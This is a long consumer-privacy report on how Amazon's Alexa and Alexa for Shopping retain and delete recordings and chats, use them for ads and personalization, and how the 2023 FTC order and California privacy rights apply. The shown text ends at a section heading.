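Suppose that on 10 June 2026 a father asks his kitchen Echo for snacks suitable for his daughter, who has a nut allergy. He doesn't return to the chat.

If a user makes a voice request on 10 June 2026 with "Don't save recordings" selected, Amazon deletes the audio that day, after processing the request, and the transcript on 10 July. With the 3-month setting, Amazon keeps both until 10 September. With the 18-month setting, it keeps both until 10 December 2027. If the user has chosen to keep everything, both remain after that date.

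The deletion dates move later if he uses the chat again. If he returns to it on 5 July to ask about birthday cakes, the transcript would stay until 4 August with "Don't save", and the recordings and transcript would stay until 5 October with the 3-month setting. A grocery chat that someone uses every week might never reach its deletion date, and its first message would last as long as its latest. For a private question, it is better to start a new chat and delete it by hand.

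Under all four settings, Amazon may keep the fact that the daughter has a nut allergy, even after the words are deleted. The father may want this, since he still needs safe snacks. If he doesn't, he has to remove the detail separately on About You.

### Requests spoken in the Shopping app

If the father speaks the same question into the Amazon Shopping app instead, Amazon deletes the recording automatically but keeps the transcript until he deletes it, according to the long Alexa FAQ that Amazon had online in May. So a setting that deletes his Echo transcripts after 30 days may not apply to transcripts from his phone.

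It is unclear whether that rule still holds. In October, Amazon's shorter privacy FAQ had nearly the same answer about reviewing and deleting requests, but without the sentence on the Shopping app. On its voice shopping page, Amazon says only that it stores and uses the transcript of a voice search as described in its Privacy Notice. Choosing automatic deletion might also count as choosing to delete, in which case the two rules would not conflict.

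A shopper who has had the 3-month setting on for a while can check in Review Alexa History whether it covers spoken shopping requests. If a spoken request from a chat that has been idle for four or five months is still there, the setting doesn't cover them, and the shopper will have to delete them by hand.

Amazon gives no separate rule for chats that people type in the store. It lists them on the history page with other Alexa conversations, so the ordinary retention settings presumably apply. A plain voice search such as "air fryer" may not appear there, because the app treats it like text typed into the search bar.

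Shoppers can also turn off the app's microphone access for shopping with the "Shop with voice" switch, which is on the You tab under Settings, Permissions and Microphone. Turning it off prevents new recordings but does not delete old transcripts.

### What stays after a deletion

Amazon has never claimed that deleting a recording removes everything connected with it. Engadget's *Amazon keeps Alexa transcripts unless you manually delete them* (2019) reported that the company keeps records of some interactions even after customers delete their recordings. Amazon defended this in a 2019 letter answering questions from Chris Coons, a US senator from Delaware. TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes* quoted Amazon's argument that customers "would not want or expect" the underlying data to be deleted with the recording.

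Keeping an alarm after the user deletes the recording makes sense, because someone who deletes "wake me at six" still wants to get up at six. The case for keeping a preference or a personal fact is much weaker, because a person who deletes a conversation about a divorce is probably trying to get rid of the subject as well as the recording. In its current FAQs, Amazon applies the same reasoning to both, saying it may keep information from conversations so that it can "remember your preferences", just as it keeps reminders so that they still go off.

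| What may remain | Example | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information given in conversation | The daughter's nut allergy | Remove it on About You, if it appears there |
| Records of products searched for | Nut-free snacks | Amazon's Alexa FAQs name no control |
| Records of what Alexa did | An order or a reminder | Cancel the reminder itself; the order stays on record |
| Notes in Remember This | A nephew's birthday | Review them under Alexa Privacy |
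| Attachments | A forwarded letter from school | Delete them in Review Attachments, though text taken from them may remain |
| Copies kept after feedback | A chat the customer marked with a thumbs-down | Amazon's Alexa FAQs name no control |
| Data held by the developer of a skill | Answers in a trivia game | Ask the developer |
| De-identified copies | A transcript without the account details | Nothing |
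| Models Amazon has already trained | Speech recognition | Nothing |

In the example of Dana's telescope, the third row matters because deleting the chat with the assistant probably wouldn't cancel the price alert, which is likely a separate record.

Users can easily create feedback copies by accident. Amazon says that when someone gives feedback, such as by pressing the thumbs-down icon in the Alexa app, it keeps a copy of the transcript or typed request, along with related information, to improve its services. It mentions this in the October FAQ but not in the corresponding answer from May. Alexa for Shopping also has a thumbs-down icon, and it is sensible to assume that it works the same way. People tend to press thumbs-down when an answer is wrong or offensive, which may be when the chat is about something personal.

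De-identified copies are those that Amazon no longer links to a customer or an account. Amazon doesn't explain how it makes them. If it removes only the account number from a transcript, a request that included a child's name and school could still reveal who made it.

Amazon says it may continue to use systems it trained on a customer's data before the customer deleted it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in a model in response to many people's examples, and it doesn't store each example as a record that someone could later find and erase. Removing one customer's influence completely would generally mean training the model again without that customer's data.

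Deletion also takes time, and Amazon doesn't say how long it can take. Until it is finished, Amazon may still use the data to personalize what the customer sees, "including by informing Alexa's responses". So if the father deletes the allergy chat on Monday and the assistant suggests nut-free biscuits on Tuesday, he can't tell whether the deletion is unfinished, Amazon has saved the allergy separately, or the assistant has looked up an earlier order. If he waited a week before testing, an unfinished deletion would be a less likely explanation.

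Deleting the chat before the About You entry seems to be the safer way to remove a fact for good. If the chat is still there, Amazon's software might use it to recreate the entry, though nobody outside Amazon has shown that this happens.

### Human review and model training

People review a sample of Alexa interactions to help train Amazon's machine-learning models. They catch misheard requests and may also judge whether a reply was accurate, appropriate and "properly personalized", so they may sometimes see personal details that shaped an answer as well as the question. Amazon may also use what people say when shopping through Alexa to improve its product search.

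Amazon gives no figure for the size of this sample, but even a small fraction can affect many homes. At a hypothetical rate of one request in 10,000, a household that made 20 requests a day would have a 52% chance of having at least one reviewed within a year.

Customers can limit this with a setting called Use of Voice Recordings, which TechRadar found in the Alexa app under Manage Your Alexa Data, below the heading "Help Improve Alexa". In 2019 an Apple contractor revealed that people who graded recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, often heard private conversations. Apple and Google suspended their review programs, while Amazon kept its own and let customers opt out. The wording of the setting, published by iClarified, allowed Amazon to use a customer's voice recordings to develop new features and to have people review them. Turning it off stopped both uses. Gadgets 360 reported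 that the setting was on by default at the time, and quoted Amazon as saying that recordings from customers who opted out would not go to reviewers.

The Use of Voice Recordings switch covers recordings, and neither its wording nor Amazon's current FAQs extend it to transcripts or typed requests. This is a serious gap for Alexa for Shopping, since most people presumably type to it. Amazon may keep typed chats away from reviewers and out of training in practice, but it hasn't promised to, even for shoppers who turn the switch off.

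Turning off the switch also doesn't delete anything or stop personalization. Someone who turns it off but leaves the retention setting on "keep" will still have years of recordings on the account. The two settings are worth changing together, because "Don't save recordings" removes the audio soon after each request, and the switch applies to any recordings Amazon still holds.

### The 2023 case over deleted recordings

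People have a reason to distrust Amazon's delete button. On 31 May 2023, the US Department of Justice sued the company on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the complaint, until mid-2019 Amazon deleted the audio when a customer asked but kept the written transcript and continued using it to improve its products, even though the play button and the text both disappeared from the screen.

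If the allegation is true, customers who checked their history in those years would have concluded that the transcript was gone when it wasn't. Likewise, an empty Review Alexa History page today shows that Amazon no longer displays the chats, but customers can't check whether it has deleted them. The government argued that people could not avoid the harm because they could not find out whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests.

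The complaint included several other allegations:

- Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.
- Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees could access customers' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need to.
- Amazon kept some location data from the Alexa app after customers had asked it to delete the data. It discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding related errors in early 2022.

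The allegation that deletion requests didn't reach copies of location data in secondary storage is the most relevant to a shopper now, because it describes a fault rather than a policy. A company with many linked systems can make that mistake unintentionally, and Amazon has since linked more of its systems by joining Alexa's memory to the store's.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the court never decided whether they were true. It agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. According to the complaint, Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue.

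The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which a judge signed on 19 July 2023, requires Amazon to delete recordings and their full transcripts when a customer asks through a method Amazon provides for the purpose. It also bars Amazon from misleading customers about what it keeps or deletes. Amazon must explain its retention and deletion practices in the Alexa FAQs or somewhere equally prominent, which is one reason those FAQs are so detailed. It must also delete the personal information in children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it.

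As the FTC summarized it, the order bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve its products. The ban starts only when Amazon processes the deletion, and the order lets Amazon keep using any "data product" it made earlier, a term that includes models and conclusions that software has drawn from a recording. If Amazon's system had already inferred from a conversation that the father buys for a child with an allergy, this order would not stop Amazon from using the inference after he deleted the conversation.

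The order's definition of voice information also leaves out typed requests. It covers audio that Amazon collects through Alexa and full transcripts of that audio, but excludes records that Amazon can't reasonably link to a person. The order applies to any comparable successor to Alexa, so it should cover speech to Alexa+. Amazon's promise to delete an adult's typed chats with Alexa for Shopping, though, depends on its own FAQs and general consumer law. Parents have a stronger position because Amazon must delete all personal information that Alexa has collected from their child if they ask.

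The order is still in force. A vice president responsible for Alexa must certify to the FTC every year until 2033 that Amazon is complying, but the order doesn't require Amazon to publish the certificates.

A private lawsuit over similar practices has gone better for Amazon. In *Garner v. Amazon*, filed in 2021, people who lived with Alexa devices accused the company of misrepresenting how it collects, uses and stores recordings. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled partly in Amazon's favor (*Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to Top Class Actions (2026), Judge Lasnik held that Amazon had clearly and repeatedly disclosed that it kept Alexa data and used it to improve its services. The judge accepted that the promises about deletion could have been misleading if Amazon kept transcripts, but found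 no evidence from which a reasonable jury could conclude that the plaintiffs had been harmed.

The plaintiffs asked the court to reinstate a class claim, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

A few Echo owners could once use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed speech on the device instead of sending the audio to Amazon's cloud. They therefore didn't have to rely on Amazon to delete their recordings. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025.

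SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported Amazon's reasons for ending the feature. The company was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on cloud processing, and it wanted to focus on the privacy controls customers used most. Fewer than 0.03% of customers used the feature.

That figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because most Echo owners could not have used the setting. It worked only in the United States, on an Echo Show 10, Echo Show 15 or fourth-generation Echo Dot set to English. The technical reason is better, since the large language models behind Alexa+ are far too big to run on a smart speaker. But it doesn't explain why Amazon couldn't have kept local processing for people willing to do without the new features.

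Amazon moved the remaining users to "Don't save recordings" unless they took action themselves. It told customers in an email quoted by Gizmodo that it would now send their recordings to the cloud, delete them after processing each request, and delete any recordings it had previously saved. A spokesperson said customers could still choose not to save recordings.

The replacement works nearly as well for someone worried about a growing archive of audio. It is less useful to someone who didn't want the audio to leave the house, because that person now has to trust Amazon to delete it. After the 2023 allegations, it isn't unreasonable to consider that a large difference.

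Amazon's current documents describe no equivalent setting. Some Echo devices have Local Voice Control, which can turn on lights and plugs while the internet is down, but it isn't a substitute because the device sends the recording to Amazon once the connection returns. A person who wants to use Alexa without giving Amazon any audio now has to type.

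## How personal data affects advertising, prices and sales

If a shopper types a question to the assistant, Amazon doesn't record their voice, but the question can still trigger an ad. Amazon sells ads in both the store's assistant and Alexa+. On 25 March 2026, it began charging US sellers for one kind of ad, called prompts.

### Paid prompts and other ads

A prompt is a ready-made question that shoppers can tap in search results or on a product page. According to Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), tapping one may open a chat or display an answer on the same page, and the seller pays for the click. PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* (2026) explains that Amazon's software, not the seller, writes the prompts, using the product page, the brand's storefront on Amazon and data from the seller's ad campaign. Amazon enrolls campaigns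 automatically, so a seller who doesn't want a prompt has to pause it.

A prompt for a desk lamp might be "Is this bright enough to read by?" Amazon generated the question to promote the lamp, though a shopper could think it came from other customers. The answer relies heavily on the seller's material, so anyone who wants to know the lamp's drawbacks would do better to ask about the complaints in its worst reviews.

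Personal data can affect who sees a prompt, because sellers can aim a campaign at a particular group of customers and prompts follow the campaign's targeting. Amazon doesn't list chats or About You entries among the sources for a prompt's wording, though its list ends with "and more".

Sponsored products can also appear in the assistant's answers. Amazon tells sellers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that a customer asking Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room is "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". On an Echo Show, Alexa+ answers product requests with what Amazon describes as a mix of organic and sponsored options. Since 22 June, ads on other companies' websites, including The New York Times, have carried questions that readers can send to Alexa for Shopping, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's New Conversational Display Ads Let Shoppers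 Chat With Alexa* (2026).

Prompts drew few clicks at first. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's Rufus Chatbot Ads Are Generating Data but Driving Minimal Sales* (2026) reported in April that one large seller had received 88 clicks from prompts since January, compared with 500,000 from all its other Amazon ads. These figures cover only one seller and were reported a month before the merger put the assistant in the main search bar.

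### Do chats and About You entries target ads?

Amazon uses what people say to Alexa for advertising. In its Alexa FAQs, Amazon says that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might then see or hear ads for cleaning products, and someone who asks for recipe ideas might get ads for cooking utensils. Amazon calls these interest-based ads. They differ from ads that respond only to the current question, such as a sponsored camera shown to someone who has just asked for cameras.

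The store's notice, *Interest-Based Ads*, is vaguer. It says Amazon uses information "such as your interactions with Amazon sites, content, or services". Chatting with Alexa for Shopping is such an interaction, and typing a detail into About You probably is too, but the notice names neither. It rules out using a name or email address to serve these ads. It allows Amazon to use demographic information from other companies if Amazon receives it without the person's direct identifiers.

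Amazon says it uses the details in About You for "personalization", but doesn't explain whether that includes ads. In April, PPC Land found that Amazon had not disclosed whether advertisers can use these profiles to choose their audience.

| Use of personal data | Status |
|---|---|
| A request to Alexa leads to related ads later | Documented |
| A question to Alexa for Shopping brings up a sponsored product in the answer | Documented |
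| Past chats with Alexa for Shopping affect which ads a customer sees later | Permitted, but not specifically documented |
| Details a customer adds to About You affect ads | Probably permitted, but not documented |
| Amazon's own guesses on About You affect ads | Unknown |
| Advertisers can select customers by their About You entries | Unknown |

Alexa can also use past conversations to help complete a sale after an ad has appeared. In Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), a customer asks Alexa for dinner ideas and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Alexa then offers to order a large pepperoni, based on the customer's favorite toppings from earlier conversations. Amazon doesn't say that the toppings caused the ad to appear.

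Amazon also says it never sells individual customer data. It can keep that promise and still earn money from the data, because an advertiser can pay to reach a group of people without receiving their names. The British version of Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* calls these groups "audiences" and says Amazon builds them from customers' shopping and entertainment interests. The advertiser can still learn something about the people who click. If a company aims an ad at people who browse classical music, it can assume that anyone who clicks belongs to that group.

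*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) argues that a company that runs a chatbot no longer needs to track people across websites, because it can infer a detailed profile from their routine questions. This describes what a company could do and isn't evidence of what Amazon does, but it explains why what happens to old shopping chats matters more than what happens to old searches for, say, batteries.

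### Turning off interest-based ads

The store and Alexa have separate settings, and changing a setting in one doesn't appear to change it in the other, so anyone who uses both would need to check each set of settings.

For the store:

1. Sign in and open the Advertising Preferences page, which Amazon links from its notice about interest-based ads.
2. Choose not to receive interest-based ads from Amazon, and save the choice if the page asks.
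3. If the page offers to delete personal information from Amazon's advertising systems, do that too. Opting out and deleting are different choices.

For Alexa:

1. In the Alexa app or on an Echo Show, go to More, Alexa Privacy and then Manage Your Alexa Data. The Alexa Privacy Settings page in a browser also works.
2. Turn off interest-based ads from Amazon.
3. Go back to Alexa Privacy and open Manage Skill Permissions and Ad Preferences. Tell other companies not to use the customer's advertising IDs for interest-based ads, and reset the IDs.

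An advertising ID is a code that lets a radio station or the maker of a skill recognize a customer without knowing the customer's name. Each company gets a different code for each device. After a customer opts out, the companies still receive the codes for purposes such as detecting fraud, and Amazon leaves it to them to honor the customer's choice.

Neither setting reduces the number of ads or stops personalized recommendations. The Alexa setting also doesn't cover ads in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when someone controls those services by voice. A shopper who opts out everywhere and then asks for a lamp can still see a sponsored lamp. It is unclear whether Alexa would still suggest pepperoni inside a pizza ad, since Amazon could class the suggestion as a recommendation.

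### The 2022 audit of Echo advertising

The best-known study of whether talking to an Echo affects ads is *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022). It examined the original Alexa and its skills, long before Alexa+.

The researchers set up ten simulated households, each with its own Echo, Amazon account and internet address. Nine each had an interest, such as pets or fashion. For each of the nine, a program installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in that category and spoke their sample commands to the Echo. The tenth, the control, used no skills.

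A browser signed in to each household's Amazon account then visited websites that auction their ad space in a way that makes the bids visible. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so higher bids suggest that information has reached them. Installing skills made no clear difference. After the program had talked to them, bids rose:

| Household | Median bid per 1,000 views | Mean bid per 1,000 views | Significantly above the control? |
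|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | Yes |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | Yes |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | Yes |
| Navigation and trips | 0.099 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | No |
| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | No |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No |
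| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |

The last column adjusts for the number of comparisons, because making nine of them raises the odds that at least one shows a difference by chance. A randomly chosen bid for the pets household would be higher than a randomly chosen control bid about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

News reports focused instead on a figure of up to 30 times more, which compares advertisers' highest bids for the health household with the control's average. The health household is one of the three whose bids, taken together, were not significantly higher. The typical bids in the table are a better guide, and they suggest an increase of roughly two to five times.

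The study used only one account per interest, and the control Echo was left unused. The bids may therefore partly reflect an active account, or some accident of a single account, instead of an interest in pets. More visits to websites couldn't fix this. The data that Iqbal and colleagues requested from Amazon are stronger evidence. For the fashion household, they listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" among the advertising interests, which Amazon had inferred from skills alone. Amazon returned no interests for most of the other households, and it once listed "Pet Supplies" for the smart-home one.

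In Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*, an Amazon spokesperson acknowledged that a purchase or a song requested through Alexa may inform ads on Amazon and on other sites. The spokesperson called many of the researchers' conclusions "inaccurate inferences or speculation" and denied that Amazon shares Alexa requests with advertising networks.

Both accounts could be true. Amazon could put a household in a group interested in fashion and let advertisers bid to reach that group, without passing on anything the household had said. The audit found that 41 other companies had matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, which helps advertisers recognize the same person, but the researchers couldn't see what information the companies' own computers exchanged. After the researchers published the audit, Amazon added a statement to its Alexa pages that it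 uses Alexa interactions to target ads.

### What later research found

For their main test of Alexa in *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) used ten new accounts for each of seven interests, so they did not have to rely on one account per interest. The test took place in the summer of 2024. They played recorded questions and commands to Echo speakers, then asked Amazon for the advertising data on each account.

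General questions about a subject produced no advertising labels. Commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the expected label on every account, after an average of 7.7 days. The same actions on Amazon's website had the same result in about the same time. So for the original Alexa, an account's advertising profile seemed to depend on shopping actions, whether spoken or clicked.

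Amazon's current example of recipe ideas goes further, because asking for a recipe is a general question. Amazon may have widened its use of conversations since 2024, or the audit may have missed a use that leaves no label in the customer's file. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only the labels Amazon disclosed.

They also tested the opt-out by turning off interest-based ads and deleting the personal information in Amazon's ad systems, and then saw only generic ads for four weeks. But they found no way to remove just one wrong label, so a customer mistakenly labeled as a pet owner had to opt out of everything or keep the label.

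No audit of this kind seems to have covered Alexa+ or Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's report to the European Commission also covers its advertising, and an independent auditor approved it without reservations. But according to Amazon, the audit describes the situation on 6 January 2026, four months before the merger, and the auditor's reasoning is confidential. With the shared memory, Amazon can draw on many more conversations than it could in 2024, so the reassuring result for general questions may no longer hold.

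### Different prices or different products?

Amazon's personalization changes which products people see, so it can lead two people to pay different amounts for a frying pan by showing one of them $25 pans and the other $60 pans. There is much less evidence that Amazon uses personalization to charge people different prices for the same pan.

The main evidence for personalized pricing at Amazon dates from 2000, when customers noticed that the company was charging people different prices for the same DVDs. Amazon replied that it had varied the prices at random, and refunded customers who had paid more. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, said the company had never tested prices based on customers' demographics and never would. That promise covers traits such as age and income, but not a budget that someone mentions to Alexa.

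Amazon openly charges some customers less, for example through Prime Day deals for members. The assistant's one-year price history suggests that everyone gets the same price, because a single chart would make little sense if each customer had a private one. The chart might not show a coupon that only some people received, however. No published test seems to either show or rule out that Amazon changes a product's price because of a chat or an About You entry.

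Personalized pricing is plausible for stores in general. In January 2025 the FTC reported that pricing consultants and software companies could help stores tailor prices using details such as a shopper's location and browsing. The FTC had studied those suppliers, not Amazon. This autumn, *How personal data is being used to control what customers see* (Aslam, Rose and Levitt, 2026) covered the use of data to change both products and prices.

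Shoppers can ask the assistant to buy an item when it drops to a target price. If Dana tells it to buy the telescope at $150, Amazon learns that Dana is willing to pay $150, which a store would need to know to set a personal price. Amazon hasn't said that it uses target prices this way. Dana could instead ask for an alert at a price a little below the real limit, but might then miss a sale price between the two, and the Echo might announce the alert.

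Two people with the same type of membership can do a rough check for personalized pricing. They can open the same product from the same seller at the same moment, with the same delivery address, and compare the price, coupon and delivery charge. Checking an hour apart proves little, because Amazon changes many prices during the day. A difference that persists across several products and days would be worth reporting.

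US law mostly allows personalized pricing. There appears to be no general federal ban, though a store can break consumer law by lying about its prices and may break civil rights law by charging people more because of their race. A 2025 New York law lets businesses use a customer's personal data to set prices by algorithm, but they must disclose this next to the price. The law doesn't cover steering customers toward more expensive products that cost everyone the same. Legislators in several other states have proposed bans, so the rules there may have changed.

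### Were Rufus users really 60% more likely to buy?

Customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who didn't, according to Amazon figures reported by PPC Land. That figure could be accurate even if Rufus had no effect on purchases, because customers chose for themselves whether to use it.

Suppose there are two kinds of shopper. Ready buyers have more or less decided to buy something, and 30% of them do. Browsers are only looking, and 10% of them buy. Neither kind is any more likely to buy after using the assistant. But ready buyers have more questions to ask, so they make up 70% of the people who use it and only 25% of those who don't:

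Users: 0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 10% = 24%

Others: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

24 is 60% more than 15, so the example matches Amazon's figure even though its assistant has no effect on sales. The numbers are invented, so they don't show that Rufus was useless. The comparison could also understate Rufus's effect, because shoppers who know exactly what they want may go straight to the product, while undecided shoppers use the assistant.

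A randomized test would show whether the assistant increases purchases. Amazon would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its shoppers but not the rest, so each half would have about the same share of ready buyers. In this example, if a third of people use the assistant when they can, ready buyers are 40% of all shoppers, and 18% of all shoppers buy. If the assistant had no effect on purchases, about 18% of each half would buy.

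Now suppose the assistant raises its users' purchase rate by a tenth, from 24% to 26.4%. Only a third of the first half would use it, so that half's rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, to 18.8%. Dividing 0.8 by one third gives the true effect of 2.4 points per user. Comparing users with everyone else would suggest that they were 76% more likely to buy, when the assistant had made them 10% more likely. With 100,000 shoppers in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.35 points, so the test could easily detect the 0.8-point rise.

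Amazon tested COSMO on about a tenth of its US traffic and found a 0.7% rise in sales. That small effect is a reason for caution when a company reports a figure of 60%.

### The $12 billion in extra sales

Amazon also credited Rufus with an estimated $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales" for 2025, up from the $10 billion it had discussed after the third quarter, as PPC Land reported. "Incremental" should mean sales that would not have happened without Rufus. "Annualized" means sales from a shorter period scaled up to a full year, so the figure isn't necessarily what customers spent in 2025. It works out to $40 for each of the 300 million people who used Rufus that year.

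The reported figures don't make clear how Amazon defines "incremental" sales, and the total could vary widely depending on the method. Of the 10,000 invented shoppers who use the assistant, 2,400 buy something. A company that credits the assistant with every purchase after a chat would count 2,400 sales. If it subtracted the 1,500 purchases expected at the non-users' rate, it would count 900. A randomized test would find no extra sales. The $12 billion is good evidence that Rufus increased sales if Amazon used a randomized test, but the true figure could be much smaller if it used either of the other methods.

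Neither figure seems to have a newer version for Alexa for Shopping. In October, Amazon reported more users and interactions, which don't measure sales. In a June post, Amazon told advertisers that almost one in five people who use a prompt then ask more about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad increases purchases by 6%. Those numbers are about ads, and Amazon doesn't explain in the post how it measured them.

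### What would show better recommendations

Even a properly measured rise in sales could have several causes. The assistant might find better products for people, make buying so easy that they think less, or steer them toward sponsored items. Amazon could distinguish these causes by recording other outcomes besides purchases in the same randomized test.

Returns are the easiest to add. Suppose the assistant raises the purchase rate from 18% to 18.8%, but the share of purchases returned rises from 10% to 15%. Out of every 10,000 shoppers, 1,880 would buy something instead of 1,800, but only 1,598 would keep it instead of 1,620, so fewer people would end up with something they wanted despite the higher sales.

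Return rates don't count cheap products that people regret buying but don't send back, so Amazon would also have to ask customers a month later whether they would buy the same thing again. Any measure of time saved would have to include people who gave up without buying, or the assistant would seem faster than it is. To judge prices, it would be useful to compare what people paid with the price of the cheapest product that met the needs they described. For example, someone who asked for a lamp for a child's room and bought a sponsored one for $45 overpaid if a similar lamp cost $20.

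Amazon doesn't seem to have published any of these measures for the assistant. Some of the assistant's best answers would also reduce Amazon's sales. For example, if the advice about error code E07 gets the Bosch dishwasher to dry properly, its owner doesn't need to order a part.

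## Using legal rights in the United States and Europe

Customers keep their legal rights even if Amazon withdraws one of its own settings, as it did with "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". In the United States, these rights vary by state, and most help only after Amazon has the data. In the European Union, Amazon must ask customers before it combines data from its store with data from another of its services.

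### What a US shopper can ask for

The United States has no general federal privacy law for online stores. Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2025) tells American customers that they consent to the company's practices by using its services. Amazon lets customers access or delete their personal information only "to the extent required by applicable law". Someone in a state without a privacy law may have no right to do either, but can still ask.

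California passed the first broad state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in 2020. Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* (2025) also mentions laws in Colorado, Oregon, Minnesota and New Jersey. The state laws differ in their details, so the table covers only California.

| Right | What a Californian can ask for | Where to ask Amazon | Main limit |
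|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The information Amazon holds, its sources, and why Amazon uses it | "Request your data" | Amazon can withhold trade secrets |
| Correction | A fix for inaccurate information | Customer Service or Data Privacy Queries | Amazon may keep the old version |
| Deletion | Removal of information Amazon collected from the customer | The same, or by closing the account | Exceptions for legal and operational needs |
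| Opting out of sale and sharing | An end to sharing data with outside companies for advertising | Your Ads Privacy Choices | Doesn't affect Amazon's own recommendations |
| Limiting sensitive data | An end to some uses of data about health, religion and similar subjects | Customer Service | Amazon says it makes no use that this right would stop |

The opt-out also works through Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends the request to every site a person visits. Amazon counted about 282 million such requests in 2024, mostly from browsers that already had the setting on, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people objected to Amazon's practices.

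None of these rights lets a Californian refuse personalization inside Amazon's own store, so the CCPA doesn't provide the opt-out from personal inferences that Arntz wanted.

### Requesting a copy

1. Sign in and open Amazon's *Manage Your Personal Information*, a help page, then follow the link "Request your data".
2. Ask for everything. If the form has no option for inferences, send Customer Service a message such as "Please include any inferences you hold about my household, body, health or interests, and the sources you drew them from."
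3. Reply to the message Amazon sends to verify the request.
4. Note the date, and compare the copy with About You when it arrives.

Step 3 is easy to miss. Amazon's US customers started about 944,000 access requests in 2024, but they canceled or didn't finish verifying roughly half of them. Amazon handled the rest in a median time of less than a day.

California law allows much longer. A business must provide the information free of charge within 45 days, which it can extend to 90 days in total, according to the text of the California Civil Code on LegalFix, a legal reference site. For a request made on 1 December 2026, the ordinary deadline is 15 January 2027 and the latest possible one is 1 March.

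The copy of a customer's data should include more than orders and addresses. California's definition of personal information includes searches, browsing, audio and inferences, and a customer can ask for the specific items as well as a list of categories. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that requests can now cover data from more than 12 months ago, which is useful for customers with old accounts.

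Amazon discloses that it collects "inference data, such as information about your purchase preferences." Its standard download may not include every sentence on About You, however. Most of the copies Amazon sent for the 2022 Echo audit listed no advertising interests. If an entry appears on the page but not in the download, the user would have good grounds to ask Amazon about it.

### Are Amazon's guesses personal data?

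In California, people have a right to know what Amazon has inferred about them if Amazon uses those inferences to build a profile. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), a formal opinion from the state's attorney general and a deputy, is the clearest authority. It considered whether people's right to know what a business holds about them extends to conclusions the business reached by itself.

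The statute lists "inferences" as personal information, and Bonta and Lee read it as covering an inference only if two conditions are met. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the law covers, such as purchase history and online activity. It must also use the inference to create a profile of the person, by predicting their preferences, characteristics or behavior.

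The law gives people access to the information a business has collected about them, including information it didn't collect from them. Bonta and Lee therefore rejected the argument that an inference is exempt because the business's own software made it. The law covers inferences whether the business bought, found or produced them.

If the shopper was right about the leggings, Amazon inferred "has flat buttocks" from purchase history. The remark describes a characteristic, and it appeared on a page whose stated purpose is personalization. The two conditions would then both hold, and Amazon would have to include the remark in a Californian's copy of their data. The remark about a husband with thin legs also meets the conditions, because the CCPA covers information about households as well as individuals. The husband might have trouble getting it himself, though, because Amazon verifies requests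 through the account, and the entry is on his wife's.

Bonta and Lee also give an example of an inference that a business doesn't have to disclose. A store might work out a customer's nine-digit ZIP code to deliver a parcel and then delete the code, without predicting anything about the customer. Amazon discloses a similar case, in which a contractor helps it make shipping addresses more accurate.

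Trade secrets are the main exception. Amazon could probably refuse to explain how its software infers anatomy from leggings, but Bonta and Lee distinguish the method from its result, and the law requires Amazon to disclose only the result. A business that withholds an inference has to explain why, and a blanket claim that the information is proprietary isn't enough. That claim would be especially weak for a sentence Amazon has already shown the customer.

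An inference that was never put into words is a harder case. A model might give the grandmother's account a score of 0.83 for "baby at home" without producing a sentence for About You. By Bonta and Lee's reasoning, the score is an inference about her, and she should get it in a form she can understand. But some models represent a customer as hundreds of numbers that have no meaning individually, and it is unclear what Amazon would have to hand over in that case.

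The opinion is persuasive, but courts don't have to follow it. Bonta and Lee wrote it before amendments took effect in 2023, but they had considered the amendments and said their conclusion would not change.

### Correcting a guess and deleting one

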